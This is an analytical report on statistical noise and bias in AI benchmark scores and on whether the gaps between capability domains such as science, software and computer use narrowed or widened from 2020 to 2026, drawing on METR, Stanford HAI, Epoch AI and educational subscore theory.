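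Repeating each task helps less when a model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. METR found this pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, where only about a third of tasks had mixed results. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of passing each of those, even unlimited runs would remove only a third of the error variance. METR's time-horizon page describes six runs per task, so adding tasks would now improve its estimates more than adding runs.

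Scores also fluctuate during training, from one saved version of a model (a checkpoint) to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of a one-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a science test, spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. They define a benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its final checkpoints, each divided by the average score. For small models, the ratio of signal to noise averaged 13.7 on knowledge tests, 5.5 on coding and 1.8 on mathematics.

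One error estimate therefore shouldn't be used for all domains. The ranking may not apply to frontier models, though, because models this small can barely do the mathematics. When Heineman and colleagues measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, instead of whether they produced it, the ratio on GSM8K rose from 1.2 to 7.0. Checkpoint noise also matters only for some questions, such as whether a training method favours mathematics over coding. Someone choosing between released models can ignore it.

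Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. METR changed its testing system in January 2026 and compared the old and new systems on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this was random variation between runs, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old system. If computer-use tests have a poor scaffold and software tests have a good one, the measured gap between the domains will include the effect of the scaffolds. This error is the same on every run, so repeating the tests or subtracting the error variance won't remove it.

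### Invalid questions

Stanford HAI's figure of 2% to 42% invalid questions seems to be a misreading of *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Truong and colleagues looked for questions whose results correlated poorly with those of the other questions, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious ones in each of nine benchmarks. Stanford HAI's percentages are evidently counts out of those 50, because its chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%, and any whole number of questions out of 50 is an even percentage. The chart's 42% for GSM8K would then mean 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%, which matches the highest rate that Truong and colleagues report.

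Truong and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 5% of all GSM8K questions are invalid, but they also count 88 of 997 (9%) as invalid based on earlier reviewers' judgments. Including marking errors makes the rate much higher. On one leaderboard, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all because of marking errors such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second place.

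Faulty questions can make the gap between domains seem to grow as models improve. Suppose one test has 2% faulty questions and another has 10%, and models always fail the faulty ones. If a model solves 50% of the valid questions in both domains, it scores 49% and 45%, a gap of 4 points or 0.16 in log-odds. If a later model solves 98% in both, it scores 96% and 88%, a gap of 8 points or 1.18 in log-odds. Larger tests with the same share of faulty questions would show the same false trend.

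### The best of many models

A frontier score is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to be too high. If ten models are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above their true score. The excess is about 0.6 standard errors with two models and 2.2 with 50.

Models that take the same test share some of the noise from its choice of questions, so only the rest of the noise contributes to this bias. Suppose ten models each have a true score of 50%. On any given question they all have the same chance of success, and these chances are spread evenly across questions, as in Miller's example. After one run each, the frontier score will average about 61% on a 30-question test, 54% on a 198-question test and 53% on a 500-question test. If each test covered a different domain, the domains would appear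 up to 9 points apart even though the models are equally strong in all three. Six runs per model would reduce this to about 4 points.

The bias also grows with the number of models tested, so popular benchmarks are more affected. Developers may add to it by testing versions that never appear in the public record. Singh and colleagues raise this concern about the LM Arena leaderboard, according to Stanford HAI. The bias shifts each domain's score upwards instead of scattering the scores around their true values, so subtracting the error variance doesn't correct it. A better approach is to pick the best model on one set of questions and take its score from another set, or at least from a fresh run.

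### When is a domain score worth reporting?

Educational testers have studied a similar question with subscores, the separate marks for parts of an exam. A pupil's low mark in algebra may be bad luck, and the total mark may be a better guide to the pupil's ability in algebra. Haberman proposed guidelines for deciding this in *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2005; journal article with the same title, 2008). A subscore adds value only if it predicts the pupil's true subscore more accurately than the total does.

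The measure of accuracy for the subscore is its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true differences between test-takers. For the total, the measure is its squared correlation with the true subscore. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the rule to an exam for primary-school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Only the mathematics score is worth reporting, because its reliability is 0.85, while the total accounts for 0.76 of the variance in true mathematics scores.

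An imaginary candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 based on her mathematics score alone, and 18.3 based on her total alone. The best estimate uses both and is 14.4. She is probably weak in mathematics, but less so than her raw score suggests.

Short tests make such profiles unreliable. Sinharay and colleagues split the exam into forms with ten mathematics and ten science questions. Of the 373 people who scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on one form, only 49% did better in science than in mathematics on a second form. In a survey of 25 real exams, 16 had no subscore worth reporting. To be worth reporting, a subscore generally needs about 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correcting for noise.

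The same rule can test an AI model's domain profile. Suppose a domain's true scores have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability across models, and a general index built from other domains has a reliability of 0.98. The index then accounts for 0.9² × 0.98, or 0.79, of the variance in true domain scores, so the domain score needs a reliability above 0.79 to pass. The table gives the domain score's reliability when scores are near 50%, for a varied group of models and for a closely matched one.

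| Questions | Varied models (true standard deviation of 15 points) | Similar models (true standard deviation of 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 198 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The 30-question test fails in both groups, and the 198-question test fails when the models are similar. Leading models are often similar, so their domain scores may reveal less about their particular strengths than those of a varied group. These figures somewhat overstate the noise, because models that answer the same questions share part of the error. Similar models may also have a lower correlation between domains, which would make domain scores more useful.

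Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut based on simulated exams:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

The correlation is again corrected for noise, and a subscore is worth reporting if the value exceeds 1. The shortcut agrees with the table in five of the six cases. The exception is the 500-question test for similar models, where the value is 0.97, just below the threshold.

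Haberman's rule applies to claims that one model is unusually strong or weak in a domain. Like a correlation, it can't show whether domains differ at the frontier, because a gap that every model shares doesn't affect comparisons between models.

### How wide one domain's interval can be

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated this interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. The upper limit is 11 times the lower one, or 3.5 doublings. One of the method's developers wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

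The interval is wide because few tasks were near the model's limit. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2.1 doublings. But people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%.

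The choice of tasks can also affect a single model's result a lot. METR (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The longest tasks may also be shorter than they seem, because tasks whose times are overestimated by chance are more likely to end up among the longest. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would shorten the leading models' horizons by 30%, with a possible range of 0% to 60%.

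An interval of 3.5 doublings corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If the computer-use horizon were equally uncertain, its gap to software would have a standard error of about 1.3 doublings, so sampling noise alone could not explain a gap of 5.6. A change in that gap is much harder to measure because it depends on four horizons, two at each date. If their errors were independent, the 95% margin on the change would be about ±3.5 doublings. Testing models on the same tasks at both dates would reduce the margin because some errors would cancel, but it would still be easy to miss a narrowing of one doubling.

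## Has the spread widened or narrowed since 2020?

Time horizons are too noisy to show a small change in the gap between two domains, but benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions are more precise. On two fixed sets of such benchmarks, one for 2020 to 2023 and one for 2024 to 2026, frontier scores moved closer together in percentage points, but the ratios between their error rates grew.

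### Frontier scores in 2026

The table lists high scores from 2026 across a range of skills. Most come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September model announcement. R&D World compiled the scores for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified, and Stanford HAI reports those for clocks and robots.

| Skill | Benchmark | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 64.2% |
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath, hardest tier | 97.6% | – |
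| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 81.2% (experts) |
| Fixing software bugs | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | – |
| Short computer tasks | OSWorld-Verified | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| Long computer tasks | OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | 72.6% | – |
| Very hard general exam | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.0% | – |
| Work in a text terminal | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | – |
| Reading clocks | ClockBench | 50.6% | 90.1% |
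| Household tasks | robots in real homes | 12% | – |

The scores range from 12% to 98.5%, but much of that range reflects how hard each test is. The mathematics score also shows how quickly such a table goes out of date. According to Stanford HAI, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from near 0% in 2024 to 31.3% at the end of 2025. The later 97.6% is from a revised version of the test. The revision probably removed some problems, because the two percentages match 15 out of 48 and 40 out of 41.

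Clock reading was a real weakness in March 2026, the date of that score. When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. Models also differed widely. GPT-5.4 read 50.6% of the clocks correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 read 8.9%, although Opus 4.6 had the highest rating on the Arena leaderboard that month.

### Two fixed panels

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough for scores several years apart to be compared. Epoch AI considers GPQA unusually durable because it lasted about two years before models saturated it. No suitable panel of benchmarks covers the whole period since 2020, so the comparison needs two panels.

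| Benchmark | Skill | Questions | Human baseline | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First panel** | | | | **2020–21** | **2023** |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 89.8% | 48.9% | 86.4% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 5,000 | 90% | 6.9% | 53.2% |
| HellaSwag | common sense | about 10,000 | 95.6% | 85.6% | 95.3% |
| **Second panel** | | | | **2024** | **2026** |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 198 | 81.2% | 54% | 96.0% |
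| SWE-bench Verified | software | 500 | – | 33.2% | 95.5% |
| OSWorld | computer use | 361 to 369 | 72.4% | 12.2% | 85.4% |

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the starting scores for MMLU and MATH in the papers that introduced those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the later MMLU score and both HellaSwag scores, and Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models gives the later MATH score. All scores in the first panel are for one answer per question, without tools.

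The second panel starts in 2024 because OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified did not exist in 2023. The science score is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54%, the best in Epoch AI's list as of June 2024. The best model at the end of 2023 scored 42%. OpenAI reported the software score when it released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the computer-use score comes from the original OSWorld paper. OSWorld's instructions have changed since then, so the computer-use row compares scores from two versions of the test.

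The next table gives the standard deviation across the three benchmarks in each panel, calculated for this report from the published scores. The log error rate is the natural logarithm of the share of questions a model gets wrong.

| Measure | First panel | Direction | Second panel | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 32.2 → 18.1 | narrower | 17.1 → 4.9 | narrower |
| Percent of human baseline | 33.5 → 18.4 | narrower | 24.8 → 0.1 | narrower |
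| Log-odds | 1.80 → 1.18 | narrower | 0.88 → 0.64 | narrower, but within the noise |
| Log error rate | 0.78 → 0.94 | wider | 0.26 → 0.58 | wider |
| Lag behind the first domain to reach its human baseline | no domain had reached it | unknown | none yet → 10 to 18 months | unknown |

The human-baseline row for the second panel covers only GPQA Diamond and OSWorld, which have scores from human test-takers.

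The log error rates in the second panel illustrate the calculation. In 2024, models failed 46% of the science questions, 66.8% of the software tasks and 87.8% of the computer tasks. The natural logarithms are −0.78, −0.40 and −0.13, with a mean of −0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.26. In 2026, the failure rates were 4.0%, 4.5% and 14.6%. Their logarithms are −3.22, −3.10 and −1.92, with a mean of −2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.58.

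We can check for noise by estimating how much each spread would vary with a different random sample of questions. In the second panel, the 95% margin on the change is about 3.7 points for percent correct, 5.7 points for percent of human baseline, 0.30 for log-odds and 0.24 for the log error rate. The fall of 0.24 in log-odds is within its margin, so it could be due to chance, but the other three changes are larger than their margins. In the first panel, all four changes are more than three times their margins, because its tests have thousands of questions.

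The margins are somewhat too wide for the 2026 scores, since Anthropic averages its SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified results over five runs, according to Agentpedia. But they leave out the largest uncertainty, the choice of benchmarks, because three tests cover only a tiny part of what AI can do.

### Why the measures disagree

The ratio between error rates can grow while the gap between scores shrinks, because models eliminated most of their errors in every domain but a larger share in some than in others. In 2024, AI failed 1.9 times as often at computer use as at science questions. By 2026 it failed 3.7 times as often, although the gap between the two scores had shrunk from 42 points to 11. In the first panel, the ratio between the error rates on MATH and HellaSwag rose from 6.5 to 10.

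The widening in the second panel depends entirely on OSWorld, the computer-use test. Without it, the spread in log error rates falls from 0.19 to 0.06. Faulty tasks may also explain the widening, since Epoch AI's review of OSWorld suggests that a perfect model would score only about 90%. If we count OSWorld scores as a share of that 90%, the spread falls from 0.26 to 0.10. The remaining failures may therefore reflect flaws in the test more than AI's skill with computers. GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified also contain faulty questions, and correcting all three tests could change the result again.

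Measuring the narrowing in percentage points also has a weakness, because scores can't exceed 100%. The second panel's three scores average 92.3% in 2026, so their standard deviation can't be above 10.9 points. The actual standard deviation is 45% of that maximum, up from 36% of the maximum in 2024, so by this measure the spread widened slightly. The first panel's spread still narrowed, from 78% of the maximum to 59%, which makes its result more convincing.

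Log-odds fall between the two. They stretch differences near the ceiling, but also gains near the floor, and computer use gained a lot from a low start. The result depends heavily on GPQA Diamond. Without it, the spread between software and computer use is 0.64 at both dates.

In 2026, AI scores about 118% of the human baseline in both science and computer use. This match is close to a coincidence, because the baselines come from different kinds of people. Experts answered the science questions in their own field, while computer science students did the computer tasks. If the science baseline were instead the 22% typical of skilled people from other fields, AI would be at 436% in science and still at 118% in computer use, and the spread would have grown from 114 points to 159.

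The choice of people has less effect on the direction of change in the first panel. The 90% baseline for MATH is the score of one person, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%. With the student as the baseline, mathematics goes from the weakest of the three skills to the strongest, at 133%, but the spread still falls, from 29.5 to 16.6.

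The lag can't show a trend in either panel, since no domain had reached its baseline at the start. In 2026, computer use passed its baseline roughly 10 to 18 months after science did, depending on which dates we use. Stanford HAI dates the first GPQA Diamond score above the experts' to late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7%. In Epoch AI's own runs, the first model to beat the experts was Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Computer use scored 66.3% in early 2026, still below its baseline, and was above it by June.

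### How one more benchmark changes the result

Adding a saturated benchmark makes the convergence look larger. If HellaSwag joined the second panel with a score of 95.3% at both dates, the spread in percentage points would fall from 31 to 4 instead of from 17 to 5, because the other scores rose while HellaSwag's was already near its maximum. Including FrontierMath's hardest tier has a similar effect. Its 2024 score of zero has no log-odds, but if we count it as half a problem solved out of 48, the spread in log-odds falls from 1.78 to 0.71, and mathematics again looks like a weak domain catching up. Replacing old tests with new ones has the opposite effect. If Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaces SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld 2.0 replaces its predecessor, the spread in 2026 is 15.7 points, almost as large as in 2024.

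The way evaluators run a test can affect the spread just as much. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. Adding the first score to the 2026 panel raises the spread from 4.9 points to 13.5, while adding the second raises it only to 5.4.

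ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard set-up compares models from different companies under the same conditions. The other score shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what the frontier score is meant to capture. A comparison across domains should use the same type of score in every domain.

The two panels don't form a single series because they use different tests, even though the first ends with a spread of 18.1 points and the second begins at 17.1. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined what happens when scores from different tests are joined, using six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa fitted a line that predicts the new score from the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test shifts every score by the same amount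 and preserves the gaps between models.

The slope was 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentage points. Switching tests would therefore leave the distances about the same in log-odds but stretch them by nearly a third in percentage points. In a more extreme case from Stanford HAI, a gap of about 1 point between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU became 9 points on MMLU-Pro. Six models are also too few to measure the slope well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 models as spread out as these six.

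### The AI Index on jagged intelligence

The AI Index is the best-known source for the view that AI is uneven. Stanford HAI pairs the Olympiad gold medal with the failure to tell the time as an illustration of "jagged intelligence". AI matches the best young mathematicians in one domain and is far below ordinary adults in the other. This is good evidence that AI was uneven in early 2026, even without a common unit, because the two results are on opposite sides of normal human ability.

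The AI Index doesn't claim that AI was becoming more uneven, and its chart of scores as percentages of a human baseline suggests the opposite. Some of the largest gains of 2025 were on tasks where AI had recently been well below people. On the chart, software engineering rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. These figures are evidently percentages of the human baseline, because the best raw score the Index lists for February 2026 is 76.8%.

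The two parts of the AI Index are compatible, because domains that already had benchmarks and attention from developers could catch up while others, such as clock reading and household robotics, stayed far behind. The Index's chart has no line for either of those two. Epoch AI similarly says that visual and spatial reasoning seems to lag behind text-only reasoning but is improving rapidly.

Two other findings from 2026 don't show whether the spread has widened or narrowed either. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index fell, but the fall comes from only two tests. Krakauer found that the general factor is weakening, which doesn't measure distances between domains.

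### Anthropic and Toby Ord

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about trends in *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to June 4, 2026. The company considers AI progress unlikely to stall because, it says, every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including ones that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

Some of the evidence comes from public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of published research from its code and data, AI scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. The rest comes from Anthropic's own work. In May 2026, Claude completed 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks without correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a standard exercise in speeding up a small training program, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in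 May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Skilled people need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

Anthropic also tested research judgement by asking models what they would do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

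Each of these measures has its own unit, so the claim relies on the shape of each trend over time, not on a common scale. In log-odds, success on open-ended tasks rose by 2.2 in six months, while the win rate on research judgement rose by only 0.5 in five months. If these figures were comparable, judgement would be improving much more slowly. They probably aren't, because a win rate against people who have taken a wrong turn is very different from a success rate. The data therefore support the claim that all these abilities are improving, but can't show whether the spread between them is narrowing.

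Anthropic itself says large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue. Its claim also covers only capabilities it can measure. If the weakest capabilities are the hardest to measure, they are missing from the comparison.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects on similar grounds, arguing that AI lags on tasks where it is hard to verify whether the work is good. Both positions can be true, since one domain can follow the same curve as another and still be years behind it. They conflict only if hard-to-verify tasks are also improving more slowly or will stop improving sooner. Measuring the lag Ord describes doesn't require a common unit, but it does require a matched standard in each domain, such as work that a competent professional would accept. For hard-to-verify tasks, people have to judge whether the work meets that standard.

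Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is a plausible cause of such a lag, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats the question as open. It suggests that harder-to-verify domains may plateau while others keep gaining from longer reasoning, or that training on checkable tasks may carry over to everything else. There is some evidence of carry-over. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, and they rebuild large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

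OpenAI's scores for two successive models are a small test of Ord's view. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and from 55.9% to 88.0% on a test of reverse-engineering software. The gains were much smaller on work that needs more judgement: from 60.5% to 63.4% on a test of professional health advice graded by another AI model, and from 47.4% to 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks. This is consistent with slower progress on hard-to-verify tasks. But on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the score rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%, although software is relatively easy to check. Verifiability therefore doesn't explain all the differences in score gains, even within a single release.
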